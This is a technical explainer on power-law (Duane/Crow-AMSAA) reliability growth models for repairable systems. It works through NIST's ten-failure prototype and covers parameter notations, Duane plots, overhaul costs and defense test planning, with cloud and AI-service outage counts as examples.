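# Power-law (Duane/AMSAA) reliability growth models for repairable systems and service failure counts

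## Repairable systems and how their failures are counted

The power-law model describes how often a machine or service fails over time when its operators repair it after each failure and return it to use. It gives the expected number of failures by time t as λt^β, where the exponent β determines whether failures become rarer or more frequent. Engineers use it for equipment under development, where testing exposes faults and designers remove them, and for machines in the field that wear out. *Assessing Product Reliability*, a chapter of the online handbook by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the chip-industry consortium SEMATECH, traces the model to J. T. Duane, who saw the pattern in plots of test data in 1964. AMSAA, an analysis agency of the US Army, developed much of the theory in the 1970s. The model is therefore also called the Duane model, the AMSAA model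 or, after the statistician Larry Crow, the Crow-AMSAA model.

Like an engine's test record, a cloud service's outage log lists the times at which a single system failed, with each failure followed by a recovery.

### Why a lifetime distribution is not enough

Much of reliability theory deals with things that fail once, such as light bulbs. A lifetime distribution F(t) gives the probability that a new unit fails by age t. It describes a population that shrinks as its members fail, until none remain.

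A repairable system is usually defined as one that, after failing in one or more of its functions, can be restored to fully satisfactory performance without replacing the whole system. *On the Statistical Modeling and Analysis of Repairable Systems* (Lindqvist, 2006) starts from this definition. Examples include a car that gets a new water pump and a website that comes back after its engineers undo a faulty update. Either can fail again, so the data are a sequence of failure times.

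NIST gives a real record of this kind for a prototype of a complex piece of equipment that ran for 1,500 operating hours. The prototype failed ten times, at hours 5, 40, 43, 175, 389, 712, 747, 795, 1299 and 1478. The gaps between failures, with the first measured from hour 0, were 5, 35, 3, 132, 214, 323, 35, 48, 504 and 179 hours.

Fitting a distribution to those ten gaps as if they were ten lifetimes ignores their order. Suppose a second machine had the same gaps in reverse, so that it ran 179 hours before its first failure, then 504, and ended with gaps of 3, 35 and 5 hours. The fitted distribution would be the same for both machines, although the first is improving and the second is deteriorating. Harold Ascher and Harry Feingold criticized this practice in a 1984 book. As Lindqvist recounts, they used simple examples to show how wrong the conclusions can be when an analyst treats gaps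 that have a trend as independent draws from one distribution.

### The count, the intensity and the MTBF

Let N(t) be the number of failures from time 0 to time t. For the prototype, N(400) is 5 and N(1500) is 10. The count rises by one at each failure and stays constant between failures. Another copy of the same machine would have failed at different hours, and the average of N(t) over many such copies is the expected cumulative count, Λ(t).

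The slope of Λ(t) is the failure intensity, u(t). Electropedia, the International Electrotechnical Commission's online vocabulary, defines it as the mean number of failures between t and t + Δt, divided by Δt, in the limit as Δt approaches zero. If the intensity stays close to 0.01 per hour, a system will have about 0.1 failures on average over the next ten hours. The intensity is also called the "rate of occurrence of failures" (ROCOF) and, in NIST's handbook, the "repair rate", which has nothing to do with how long repairs take.

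The standard estimate of mean time between failures (MTBF) is t/N(t), the elapsed time divided by the number of failures so far. For the prototype, that is 1500/10, or 150 hours. This cumulative MTBF is an average since time 0. The MTBF at the present moment is 1/u(t), which can differ greatly from the average if the intensity u(t) has been changing.

Lindqvist allows time to be measured by any quantity that never decreases, such as calendar time, operating hours, cycles or kilometers. The standard models assume that repair takes no time, which is harmless when the clock counts only operating hours. With calendar time, the assumption is an approximation, but the error is usually small. If a service is down for 1% of the year, its operating time and calendar time differ by 1%.

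The rule for what counts as a failure can greatly change N(t). Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, assembled a registry of outages at AI providers from January 2025 to October 2026, which included 5,291 status reports from 17 vendors of foundation models. Merging reports of the same event left 3,085 incidents, of which 709 were disruptions of between one hour and 24 hours that affected software developers. N(t) therefore varies by a factor of about seven depending on the rule, and changing the rule partway through a record would look like a change in reliability. The source of the record also matters. *Cloud Uptime Archive* (2025), a collection of outage data for web, cloud and gaming services, includes both operators' status reports and users' complaints, and found a time lag between the two.

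### Failure intensity and the hazard rate

"Failure rate" can mean either the failure intensity or the hazard rate of a single lifetime, h(t) = f(t)/[1 − F(t)], where f(t) is the probability density corresponding to F(t). The hazard rate is the rate at which units that have survived to age t fail in the next instant. Electropedia defines it only for non-repairable items, conditional on no failure before t.

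The failure intensity is not conditional on the system having run without a failure. The prototype had failed eight times by hour 800, and its failure intensity at that hour is still well defined. The hazard rate of its first lifetime at hour 800 describes a machine that has run 800 hours without a failure, but the prototype first failed after five hours. NIST even calls it incorrect to speak of hazard rates for repairable systems.

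Analysts have gone wrong by confusing the hazard rate of the gaps between failures with a system's failure rate over time. In a 1963 paper that Lindqvist discusses, Frank Proschan examined the air conditioners on 17 Boeing 720 airplanes and found no significant trend over time. Yet when he pooled the gaps from all the planes, the hazard rate fell as the gaps grew longer, as if an air conditioner became less likely to fail the longer it ran without trouble. He attributed this to each plane having its own constant failure rate. The long gaps came mostly from the better planes, so the pooled hazard rate fell even though no machine improved. Lindqvist reports a later fit of a broader model that confirmed the differences between planes and also found a slight trend toward more frequent failures over time (p = 0.022).

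### The Poisson process

To get from an intensity to the probability of a particular count takes a further assumption, and the usual one is that failures follow a Poisson process. Cut time into very short slices. In each slice the system fails with probability u(t)Δt, whatever happened in the other slices. Counts in separate intervals are then independent, and the number of failures between times a and b has a Poisson distribution with mean m = Λ(b) − Λ(a):

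P(k failures between a and b) = m^k e^(−m) / k!

If the intensity is a constant u, the process is a homogeneous Poisson process. Then Λ(t) = ut, and the distribution of the number of failures in an interval depends only on the interval's length. The times between failures are independent and exponentially distributed with mean 1/u. The exponential distribution is memoryless, so a machine that has run 300 hours without failing is as likely to fail in the next hour as one repaired a minute ago. NIST justifies the model by observing that many kinds of equipment have a high failure rate when new, a long period at a steady rate, and a rising rate in old age, and that most systems spend most of their lives in the steady period. At one failure per 150 hours, a 500-hour run has a mean of 3.3 failures and about a 3.6% chance of none.

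If the intensity changes with time, the process is non-homogeneous, and the formula above still holds. Counts in separate intervals remain independent, but the gaps between failures no longer share one distribution. After a failure at time T, the probability that the system runs a further x hours without another is exp(−[Λ(T + x) − Λ(T)]), which depends on T. The power-law process is the case in which Λ(t) = λt^β. *Active Learning For Repairable Hardware Systems With Partial Coverage* (2025) uses it for hardware, with instantaneous repairs, because it can represent rising, falling and constant intensities.

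Independence is a strong assumption for services. A hurried repair may bring a service down again an hour later, and one underlying fault may produce several entries in a log. Either makes failures bunch together, so the count varies more than a Poisson count would. A Poisson count with a mean of ten has a standard deviation of about 3.2, and a forecaster who relies on that figure for bunched data will be too confident. Merging duplicate reports, as Wu did, removes some of the bunching, but not the part that comes from outages causing one another.

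### Minimal repair and renewal

Whether a Poisson process suits a system depends on what a repair does to the system. The two idealized cases in reliability theory are minimal repair, which returns the system to its condition just before it failed, and renewal, or perfect repair, which makes it as good as new.

A machine whose first failure has a hazard rate of t/10,000 per hour at age t hours starts with a rate of zero and reaches 0.01 at hour 100. If it fails then and the repair renews it, the rate drops to zero and climbs back to 0.005 over the next fifty hours. After a minimal repair, the rate is still 0.01 and rises to 0.015 over the same period, just as if the failure had never happened. Over 1,000 hours the machine will fail about 8 times on average if every repair renews it and 50 times if every repair is minimal. With renewals, the failure intensity soon settles near 0.008 per hour,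 or one failure every 125 hours, even though the hazard rate rises throughout each new life.

Under renewal, the gaps between failures are independent and share one distribution, so the lifetime methods that fail for the prototype are correct. Under minimal repair, the failures form a Poisson process with changing intensity u(t), which has the same formula as the hazard rate of the first failure. ReliaSoft's *Repairable Systems Analysis*, a chapter of a software company's reference guide, explains the difference with a socket and a car. A socket that receives a new component each time the old one fails is a renewal process. A car contains many such sockets, and replacing the water pump leaves all the other parts at their old ages, so the car is in nearly the same condition as before the pump failed.

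Repair rarely renews a whole system. *Hazard Functions, Renewal Rates and Peril Rates* (Ascher, 1970) shows this for a system of two parts and an analyst who knows nothing about the first failure. The time to the first failure and the time from the first to the second are independent and identically distributed only if both parts have constant hazard rates, so that an old part is as good as a new one. Failures then follow a Poisson process with constant intensity, which is a special case of both the renewal process and the nonhomogeneous Poisson process, as *G1-Renewal Process as Repairable System Model* (Kaminskiy and Krivtsov, 2010) points out.

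Imperfect repair lies between minimal and perfect repair, and removes some but not all of the system's accumulated age. For an online service, a restart is close to minimal repair, since the fault that caused the outage is still there. A permanent fix instead leaves the service better than it was just before it failed.

The prototype in NIST's example had fixes of that permanent kind. A review board traced every failure to its root cause, and engineers changed the design and the choice of parts while the test went on, so these were not strictly minimal repairs. A Poisson process with a falling intensity represents the improvement as a smooth function of test time, without a separate drop at each fix. This simplification is reasonable if the fixes are many and small, but poor if a single redesign produced most of the improvement.

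### A constant rate fitted to the ten failures

The estimate of 150 hours is the right summary if the intensity never changed. The gaps give reason to doubt it. The first five average 78 hours and the last five 218. Dividing the test into three equal parts shows the same thing:

| Operating hours | Failures | Hours per failure | Failures expected at one per 150 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–500 | 5 | 100 | 3.3 |
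| 500–1000 | 3 | 167 | 3.3 |
| 1000–1500 | 2 | 250 | 3.3 |

An operator who takes over the machine at hour 1,500 needs to estimate how often it will fail from then on. At the average rate of one failure per 150 hours, it would fail ten times in the next 1,500 hours, but at the rate of the last 500 hours it would fail six times. The average gives full weight to the failures at hours 5, 40 and 43, although the engineers have since changed the design. It also understates the early failure rate, because it includes the later hours, when the machine failed less often.

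The running value of t/N(t) also fluctuates. It reached 119 hours at the sixth failure, then fell to 99 by the eighth because three failures came within 83 hours. It then rose to 162 just before the ninth, so an MTBF quoted during the test would have depended on the day.

Ten failures give a rough estimate of the rate, though. Precision improves only with the square root of the number of failures, so even if the rate was constant, the standard error on 150 hours is about 47 hours. No single row of the table is remarkable either. At a constant rate of one failure per 150 hours, a 500-hour stretch would contain five or more failures about a quarter of the time, and two or fewer about a third of the time. The lengthening gaps suggest that reliability improved, as one would expect since the engineers were removing faults throughout. A formal trend test, which uses the time of every failure in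 the 1,500 hours, is needed to tell whether the lengthening is more than luck.

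## The power-law intensity and the meaning of its shape parameter

The prototype's gaps lengthened while its engineers were removing faults, and a constant intensity cannot describe that. The power-law process can, with two parameters. It is a Poisson process whose expected cumulative count is

Λ(t) = λt^β, with λ and β both positive.

The failure intensity is the slope of this curve, so differentiating gives

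u(t) = λβt^(β−1).

The intensity u(t) is proportional to t^(β − 1), so it falls as the system ages if β is below 1 and rises if β is above 1. At β = 1, u(t) equals the constant λ and the model reduces to the homogeneous Poisson process. *Crow AMSAA* (2026), a help page for the statistics package JMP, describes a system with β below 1 as improving and one with β above 1 as deteriorating.

### Three systems with ten expected failures

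With time measured in hours, three systems with shape parameters of 0.5, 1 and 1.5 and scale parameters of 1, 0.1 and 0.01, respectively, each have ten expected failures in their first 100 hours.

| β | Expected failures by hour 25 | By hour 100 | By hour 400 | Failures per hour at hour 25 | At hour 100 | At hour 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 10 | 40 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
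| 1.5 | 1.25 | 10 | 80 | 0.075 | 0.15 | 0.30 |

The failure total at hour 100 does not distinguish the systems, but over the next 300 hours they will fail 10, 30 and 70 times on average.

Doubling the time multiplies the expected count by 2^β, because Λ(2t) = λ(2t)^β = 2^β Λ(t). The factor is 1.41 for the first system, 2 for the second and 2.83 for the third. For each system, it is the same from hour 100 to 200 as from hour 1,000 to 2,000. *Multiple repairable systems under dependent competing risks with nonparametric Frailty* (2020) describes β as an elasticity, meaning that a 1% increase in time increases the expected number of failures by about β%.

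The intensity changes by a factor of 2^(β−1) each time the system's age doubles. For the improving system, it falls 29% between hours 100 and 200 and another 29% between hours 200 and 400. The trend per hour or per month therefore weakens with age. The same 29% drop takes one more year for a one-year-old service and ten more years for a ten-year-old service with the same β.

The shape parameter has no units, but λ depends on the unit of time. Measuring in days instead of hours multiplies λ by 24^β, so the three scale parameters change from 1, 0.1 and 0.01 to 4.9, 2.4 and 1.2. The first is a hundred times the third in hours, but only about four times the third in days. Comparing the λ of two systems is therefore meaningless unless they have the same β.

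### Current and average time between failures

Replacing the observed count by its expectation, the cumulative MTBF is

t/Λ(t) = t^(1−β)/λ,

and the instantaneous MTBF is

1/u(t) = t^(1−β)/(λβ).

The instantaneous MTBF equals the cumulative MTBF divided by β at every t. At hour 100 all three systems have a cumulative MTBF of 10 hours, but the instantaneous MTBF is 20 hours for the improving system, 10 for the steady one and 6.7 for the deteriorating one. Both quantities are proportional to t^(1−β), so each plots on logarithmic axes as a straight line, like those Duane had seen in test data, with slope δ = 1 − β, called the growth slope.

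NIST's *Power law (Duane) model* gives a fitted β of 0.48 for the prototype. With that β, the cumulative MTBF of 150 hours corresponds to an instantaneous MTBF of about 310 hours at the end of the test. If the trend continued, the machine would fail four times on average in the next 1,500 hours, compared with ten at the overall average rate. The 310-hour figure is rough because ten failures are too few to estimate β precisely.

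### When an overhaul pays

Whether β exceeds 1 also settles whether scheduled overhauls can save money. In an article on fleets of repairable machines, Crow considers a policy of overhauling each machine after T hours. If a repair costs C1, an overhaul costs C2, and the overhaul returns the machine to the start of its cycle, the average cost per hour is

(C2 + C1λT^β)/T.

Waiting longer spreads the cost of the overhaul over more hours. Repairs, though, cost C1λT^(β−1) per hour, which grows with T only if β is above 1. In that case the cheapest interval is

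T0 = [C2 / (λ(β − 1)C1)]^(1/β).

If β is 1 or less, there is no such minimum, and the operator should never overhaul, because an old machine fails no more often than a new one.

Crow's example is a hypothetical fleet in which a repair costs $29,860 and an overhaul costs $100,000. It uses a β of 1.774, the upper confidence limit, because the sample is small. The cheapest overhaul interval is 3,237 hours, and extending the interval to that from 1,500 hours cuts the cost from $88.60 to $70.68 per hour. As Crow notes, a real overhaul may not fully restore a machine, in which case the saving would be smaller.

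### Notations in use, and two opposite meanings of β

Crow and JMP use λ and β as above. *Non-Standard Asymptotics* instead uses a scale θ, so that the expected count is (t/θ)^β, and *Objective Bayesian Inference for Repairable System Subject to Competing Risks* (2018) uses the same form with μ in place of θ. In this form, the scale is the time at which the expected count reaches one. It is 1, 10 and 21.5 hours for the three example systems.

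NIST's *NHPP power law* first gives the expected number of failures as at^b, where b is Crow's β, and then writes the intensity as αt^(−β), where β is the growth slope. The second form also appears in two papers on cloud services, *Failure Process Characteristics of Cloud-Enabled Services*, by Tola, Jiang and Helvik, and *Expectiles as basis risk-optimal payment schemes in parametric insurance* (2025), which is about insurance that pays a preset amount after an outage. In *A Misperception in Reliability Growth Modelling*, a NASA paper, Jones (2022) writes the cumulative failure rate as kt^(−α), where α is the growth slope.

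| Source | Expected count | Intensity | Crow's β | Crow's λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crow, JMP | λt^β | λβt^(β−1) | β | λ |
| *Non-Standard Asymptotics* | (t/θ)^β | (β/θ)(t/θ)^(β−1) | β | θ^(−β) |
| NIST, first form | at^b | abt^(b−1) | b | a |
| NIST, second form; Tola and colleagues; *Expectiles as basis risk-optimal payment schemes in parametric insurance* | αt^(1−β)/(1−β) | αt^(−β) | 1 − β | α/(1 − β) |
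| Jones | kt^(1−α) | k(1 − α)t^(−α) | 1 − α | k |

A smaller β means faster improvement in Crow's notation, where 1 means no trend, but slower improvement in NIST's second form, where 0 means no trend. A negative value must come from the second form, because Crow's β is always positive. A value between 0 and 1 means improvement in both forms, so the two are easy to confuse.

The insurance paper shows how large the error can be. Its improving service has a β of 0.38 and 4.25 expected outages in the first year. Crow's β is therefore 1 − 0.38 = 0.62, and the expected four-year total is 4.25 × 4^0.62, or about 10 outages. Using 0.38 as Crow's β would give 7.2. The error is hard to notice near 0.5, as with the prototype, whose growth slope is 0.52 and whose β in Crow's notation is 0.48.

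Symbols can also change meaning within a single source. Tola and colleagues fit an exponential law as an alternative, with intensity exp(α + βt). A negative β means improvement in that model, but a positive β means improvement in their power law. NIST's fitting page labels its scale estimate α, but the formula gives what NIST elsewhere defines as a. For the prototype, a is 0.29 and α is 0.14. Treating 0.29 as α and dividing it by β, as the table's conversion from α to λ requires, would double the expected count.

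### The Weibull distribution of the first failure

The system has not failed by time t if N(t) = 0, and a Poisson count with mean λt^β is zero with probability exp(−λt^β). The time of the first failure therefore has the distribution function

F(t) = 1 − exp(−λt^β).

The time to first failure follows a Weibull distribution, a standard lifetime model, with shape β. Its hazard rate is λβt^(β−1), the same formula as the intensity, as it must be under minimal repair. In Crow's account, the power-law process extends this model of the first failure to the failures that follow.

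This link led to the name "Weibull process", which Rigdon and Basu call misleading and NIST advises against. The gaps after the first failure do not follow a Weibull distribution, except when β = 1, where every gap is exponential.

Fitting a Weibull distribution to the gaps between failures gives the same shape, about 0.79, for the prototype and for the machine with its gaps in reverse order. The power-law β, computed by NIST's formula over 1,500 hours, is 0.48 for the prototype and 1.84 for the reversed machine. The Weibull shape describes how the hazard changes with time since the last repair, not with the machine's age.

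HBK's *Avoiding a common mistake in the analysis of repairable systems* gives another example of such a fit. An analyst treats 19 distances between failures as the lifetimes of 19 separate systems, fits a Weibull distribution with shape 1.10, and concludes that a driver has a 57% chance of finishing a 200 km race. HBK rejects the figure because the distances are not independent draws from one distribution. The calculation also assumes that the vehicle starts the race as good as new.

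### The wait for the next failure

Let W be the wait from age t until the next failure. Putting the power law into the Poisson probability of no failure between t and t + x gives the distribution function

P(W ≤ x) = 1 − exp(−λ[(t + x)^β − t^β]).

The formula holds whether the system failed a moment ago or has run for weeks without failing, because under minimal repair the failure intensity depends only on the system's age. For the three example systems at hour 100, the chance of running ten more hours without failure is 61% at β = 0.5, 37% at β = 1 and 21% at β = 1.5.

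Without the minus sign in the exponent, the formula would give a negative probability, because the bracket is positive and the exponential would exceed 1. *Expectiles as basis risk-optimal payment schemes in parametric insurance* omits the sign in a footnote on possible extensions. For the paper's steady service, which has 4.25 outages a year, the printed formula gives a probability of −7.4 for an outage within six months, when the correct value is 88%.

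The mean of W is close to the instantaneous MTBF but not equal to it, because the intensity keeps changing during the wait. At β = 0.5 and λ = 1, the mean is exactly 2 + 2√t and the instantaneous MTBF is 2√t, which gives 22 and 20 hours at hour 100, and 202 and 200 hours at hour 10,000. For the deteriorating system at hour 100, the mean wait is about 6.5 hours, slightly shorter than the MTBF of about 6.7. Engelhardt and Bain (1986), in *On The Mean Time Between Failures For Repairable Systems*, proved that the two quantities become proportional as the system ages. They recommended using the reciprocal of the intensity for assessment because statisticians had studied it more.

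Solving the formula for the next failure time also gives a way to simulate the process. NIST raises the last failure time to the power β, adds an exponentially distributed random number with mean 1/λ, and raises the sum to the power 1/β. Its example, with λ = 0.2 and β = 0.4, produced 13 failures. The ninth came at hour 3,427, the tenth at hour 11,871, and the eleventh only 107 hours later. The probability of waiting at least that long for the tenth failure was about 3.5%, which is not very surprising for one of 13 waits. Failure times can therefore look very irregular even when the process follows the model exactly.

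### Where the formula breaks down

When β is below 1, the intensity grows without limit as t approaches zero. The model is still mathematically valid because the expected count stays finite: the system with β = 0.5 has one expected failure in its first hour. But a real machine does not start with an infinite failure rate. Littlewood's *Rationale for a Modified Duane Model* (1984) derives a variant with a finite initial rate from the removal of design faults. Engineers who plan tests often use a simpler remedy. The US Department of Defense handbook *Reliability Growth Management* (2011) holds the MTBF constant through an initial period and lets it grow only afterwards. According to the handbook, a curve through the origin is generally unreasonable for planning but does little harm when engineers check progress well after the start.

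The opposite problem occurs when β is above 1, because the intensity starts at zero. A new system has a finite, nonzero failure rate only when β = 1.

As an improving system ages, its intensity approaches zero without reaching it, and its MTBF grows without limit. The system with β = 0.5 has an instantaneous MTBF of 200 hours at hour 10,000 and 2,000 hours at hour 1,000,000. The expected number of failures also grows without limit, with the hundredth failure at about hour 10,000 and the thousandth at about hour 1,000,000. Models that assume a finite number of faults, which are common for software, limit the total number of failures.

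Jones objects to the power law's endless improvement. Reliability growth usually stops once the failure rate is low enough, after which rare or uncorrectable faults cause failures at a constant rate. Fitting a power law to a record that includes this period pushes the estimated growth slope toward zero, so the estimate understates how fast the system improved at first. Jones adds a constant floor to the power law and ends the growth at a chosen time. NIST similarly assumes that the intensity stays at its last value once engineers stop making changes. For the prototype, this assumption gives 4.8 expected failures in the 1,500 hours after the test, compared with 4.0 if the trend continued.

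The intensity of a power law always rises if β > 1 and always falls if β < 1, so a single power law cannot represent equipment that improves when new, holds steady for years and then wears out. A service that improved for two years and deteriorated in the third could well have a fitted β near 1, the value for a service with no trend.

### Causes and severity

β describes the direction and speed of a trend, but many causes can produce the same value. Crow associates β below 1 with infant mortality (the early failure of weak parts) and β above 1 with wearout. These are likely explanations for a gearbox, but an online service does not wear out, and a rising count may instead reflect more users, more frequent software changes or fuller reporting. Tola and colleagues treat each cloud service as a black box because incident reports do not always give the root cause.

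An estimate of β can also rest on little data. *Expectiles as basis risk-optimal payment schemes in parametric insurance* derives its three trends from four-year totals of 39 outages for Heroku, 17 for Amazon and 10 for Microsoft. One total cannot determine two parameters, so the paper assumes that all three services had the same expected number of outages in the first year. Heroku's implied β of 1.6, in Crow's notation, depends on that assumption and is not evidence that the service deteriorated.

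The model also does not measure severity. It counts a two-minute interruption and a two-day outage as one failure each. The insurance paper uses a separate distribution for durations, with a mean that rises from about 9 hours in the first year to about 19 in the fifth. For its improving service, expected outages fall 65%, from 4.25 in the first year to 1.5 in the fifth, but expected hours of outage fall only about a quarter, from 39 to 29. The steady service has a β of exactly 1 in Crow's notation, yet its customers lose twice as many hours in the fifth year as in the first.

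## Duane's plot, Crow's model and reliability growth in testing

The power law came to reliability engineering from records of systems under development. Duane (1964), in *Learning Curve Approach to Reliability Monitoring*, reported that several complex electromechanical and mechanical systems had improved at very similar rates during development. According to *Reliability Growth Models*, a British guide in the Applied R&M Manual for Defence Systems, the data covered five types of system, including hydromechanical devices, aircraft generators and a jet engine.

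For each type, Duane divided total failures since the start of the program by total operating hours. He plotted this cumulative failure rate against the hours on log-log axes. The points fell along straight lines with slopes of about −0.4 to −0.5, so each doubling of operating time cut the cumulative failure rate by 24% to 29%. Factories use learning curves of the same form for the labor each unit takes. Duane proposed using his curve to monitor development, predict growth and plan test programs.

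Growth slopes vary more in later records. The Department of Defense handbook, MIL-HDBK-189C, rejects Duane's suggestion that 0.5 could serve as a universal slope. It gives a historical range of 0.23 to 0.53, with a mean of 0.34, for systems whose use is measured in time or distance. NIST's *Duane plots* gives a rule of thumb of 0.3 for a minimally effective test and 0.6 for the best improvement programs. The slopes in ReliaSoft's *Duane Model* run from 0.24 for a computer system to 0.65 for aerospace electronics. The 0.65 counts only relevant failures and drops to 0.57 when every malfunction is included, so part of the spread comes from the counting rule.

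### Building the plot from ten failures

Engineers now usually plot the cumulative MTBF, the reciprocal of Duane's failure rate, so that improvement appears as a rising line. If the i-th failure comes at time t, its point is plotted at height t/i. The sixth failure of NIST's prototype came at hour 712, so its point is at 712/6, or about 119 hours.

| Failure i | Time t (hours) | t/i (hours) | ln t | ln(t/i) |
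|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5.0 | 1.61 | 1.61 |
| 2 | 40 | 20.0 | 3.69 | 3.00 |
| 3 | 43 | 14.3 | 3.76 | 2.66 |
| 4 | 175 | 43.8 | 5.16 | 3.78 |
| 5 | 389 | 77.8 | 5.96 | 4.35 |
| 6 | 712 | 118.7 | 6.57 | 4.78 |
| 7 | 747 | 106.7 | 6.62 | 4.67 |
| 8 | 795 | 99.4 | 6.68 | 4.60 |
| 9 | 1299 | 144.3 | 7.17 | 4.97 |
| 10 | 1478 | 147.8 | 7.30 | 5.00 |

The slope of a straight line through these points estimates 1 − β. To fit the line by least squares, let x be ln t and y be ln(t/i), with means 5.45 and 3.94. The slope is

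Σ(x − 5.45)(y − 3.94) / Σ(x − 5.45)² = 19.35/31.54 = 0.61.

The estimate of β is therefore 0.39. The line accounts for 99% of the variation in ln(t/i).

NIST prefers a formula based on maximum likelihood, a method that chooses the parameter values under which the observed data are most probable. The formula gives a growth slope of 0.52 and a β of 0.48 for the same ten failures. At the end of the test, the least-squares line implies a current MTBF of about 420 hours, compared with NIST's estimate of 310 hours.

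### Why the line looks better than it is

A fit of 99% is weaker evidence here than it would be for ten independent measurements, because each point contains all the earlier ones. The ninth cumulative MTBF is eight-ninths of the eighth plus one-ninth of the latest gap, or (8 × 99.4 + 504)/9 = 144.3 hours. That gap of 504 hours, the longest in the record, thus raised the cumulative MTBF by only 45 hours. Much of the apparent agreement between x and y also arises because t appears on both axes, and t grows about 300-fold between the first failure and the tenth while i grows only tenfold.

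The fitted line can be badly misleading, as it is for the machine with the same gaps between failures in reverse order. That machine's cumulative MTBF falls from 342 hours at the second failure to 148 at the tenth, and NIST's formula gives a β of 1.84, which means clear deterioration. The least-squares slope is −0.06, which gives a β of 1.06, or almost no trend. The first failure came at hour 179, and that one low point at the far left of the plot nearly cancels the effect of the later decline on the slope.

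Late changes in reliability barely show on a Duane plot. If a faulty design change after hour 1,478 made the prototype fail every 50 hours, three more failures would lower the cumulative MTBF from 148 to 125 hours. On the logarithmic axis, this drop is about 5% of the distance the points had climbed. The Applied R&M Manual for Defence Systems therefore recommends using a moving average alongside the plot late in a program.

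The fitted line also tends to be too steep. Each point is plotted at a failure, just after the count has gone up by one and t/N(t) has dropped. At the prototype's second failure it dropped from 40 hours to 20, but at the tenth only from 164 to 148. So the points tend to lie below the true curve t/Λ(t), with the largest shortfall at the start. The size of the shortfall does not depend on λ or β, because the expected count Λ(t) always grows by an exponentially distributed amount with mean 1 between failures. Averaged on the logarithmic scale, the shortfall is 44% at the first failure, 24% at the second and 5% at the tenth.

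As a result, a least-squares line through the average positions of the first ten points has a slope of about 0.17 for a machine that is not improving. For a machine with a β of 0.48, the slope is 0.60, almost exactly what the prototype gave. The method therefore probably accounts for most of the gap between 0.52 and 0.61. *Properties of the Duane plot for repairable systems* (Rigdon, 2002) questions the common claim that a power-law process implies a linear Duane plot.

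Engineers who draw the line by hand have long compensated for some of this. The British manual advises starting the plot at about 100 hours, while still counting the earlier failures, and giving later points more weight. Leaving out the prototype's three points before hour 100 lowers the least-squares slope to 0.57.

### Crow's step from a line to a probability model

Duane's equation describes a line but not how far the data should scatter around it. Taken literally, it fixes the number of failures by any given hour. Larry Crow, working at AMSAA in the 1970s, kept the curve but made λt^β the expected count of a Poisson process, so the actual count could vary around it.

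With that change, any choice of λ and β assigns a probability to every possible failure record. An analyst can estimate the parameters by maximum likelihood, put confidence limits on the current MTBF, and test whether a record is too irregular for the model. Crow's line differs from Duane's on the same data because the two estimation methods differ. The model does not explain why growth follows a power of time, though. ReliaSoft's guide acknowledges that no theory allows engineers to derive the slope of Duane's line before a test. They have to take it from similar equipment.

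### Planning, tracking and projecting

The Department of Defense handbook distinguishes repairs, which are minimal, from fixes, which change the design, the manufacturing process or the operating procedures to lower the failure rate. Reliability growth comes from fixes, and the handbook uses separate models for planning them, tracking their effect and projecting the benefit of fixes not yet made.

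Planning takes place before there are test data. In Crow's planning model, the MTBF has an average value M1 during the first test phase, which ends at time t1. After that it follows

M(t) = M1 (t/t1)^δ / (1 − δ),

where δ is the growth slope. The planner solves this for the test time that would reach the goal. The answer is very sensitive to δ. In the British manual's example, raising an MTBF from 60 to 600 hours takes 9,000 test hours at a slope of 0.40 but 7,600 at 0.41. Nobody can forecast a slope to a hundredth.

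The formula also sets no upper limit on MTBF, although a real program has one. Engineers will correct only some failure modes (the ways a system fails), and few fixes remove a mode completely. If they can address 95% of the initial failure rate and their fixes remove 70% of each mode's rate, MTBF can reach at most 1/(1 − 0.95 × 0.70), or about three, times its initial value. A planning curve with a modest slope of 0.3 exceeds that limit once total test time passes about 12 times the length of the first phase. The handbook therefore recommends comparing the planned MTBF with the limit, which it calls the growth potential.

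Tracking estimates the MTBF that the current design has reached, usually from one test phase's data. Analysts add up the operating hours of all prototypes and fit the power law to the failures. Early failures lower this estimate less than they would lower a plain average, because the fitted trend accounts for the improvement since then.

Tracking can also reveal that a program has fallen behind its plan. In the handbook's example, the plan is to reach an MTBF of 70 hours after 1,875 test hours. With a slope of 0.25, this implies an MTBF of about 60 hours at hour 1,000. Analysts simulate 2,500 failure records that follow the plan and estimate the MTBF at hour 1,000 from each. A fifth of the estimates are about 46 hours or less, so managers treat an estimate that low in the real test as a warning. A program exactly on plan would therefore trigger the warning one time in five. A program whose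 true MTBF is 50 hours would trigger it less than half the time, because about twenty failures are too few to distinguish 50 hours from 60.

Projection estimates a system's reliability after fixes that engineers have designed but not yet tested. In a simulated example from the handbook, a system fails 42 times in 400 hours, an MTBF of 9.5 hours. Ten failures come from modes that nobody will correct, and 32 come from 16 modes that engineers will fix after the test. They judge that the fixes will remove between 46% and 92% of each mode's failures. If so, the system would fail a projected 17.8 times in another 400 hours, an MTBF of about 22 hours.

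That estimate leaves out the failure modes that have not yet appeared. Crow's projection model applies the power law to the first appearances of new modes instead of to all failures. At the end of the test, new modes were still appearing about once every 31 hours, and allowing for them reduces the projected MTBF to about 15 hours. The rates used in the simulation imply that finding and fixing every correctable mode would bring the MTBF to only about 20 hours, so the estimate of 22 hours was too high. Even the lower projection depends on engineers' opinions of how well their fixes will work.

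### The premises of a smooth growth curve

Tracking with a single power law assumes that testing exposes faults and that engineers fix them while the test continues. The true failure rate then falls in many small steps, which the power-law curve approximates. A test that stops at every failure until a fix is in place fits the model most closely, but the handbook calls this impractical in most situations. In practice, engineers install some fixes during a test phase and delay others until its end.

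For example, a system might fail ten times in its first 100 hours while engineers record faults without fixing them. If they then install all the fixes at once and the system fails five times in the next 100 hours, its MTBF rises from 10 hours to 20. A power law through both cumulative totals has a β of 0.58 and gives a current MTBF of 22.8 hours. It predicts 7.5 failures over another 200 hours, while a system with no further fixes would be expected to have ten.

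The usual approach is to fit each phase separately and use projection for the jump between phases. CSIAC (2013), a handbook on software reliability and security testing, advises against using a tracking model to assess the latest configuration or extrapolate to a later milestone if the timing of fixes has made the model fit poorly. Following this advice requires noticing the poor fit, which is hard with a dozen failures.

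The power law's assumption of smooth growth is questionable even within a test phase. In the chapter *Reliability Growth Models* (2015), a US National Research Council panel on defense systems objects that the power law makes reliability rise continuously during testing, even when nobody changes the design. The panel cites as more plausible a 1993 model by Sen and Bhattacharyya in which reliability improves only when engineers alter the system.

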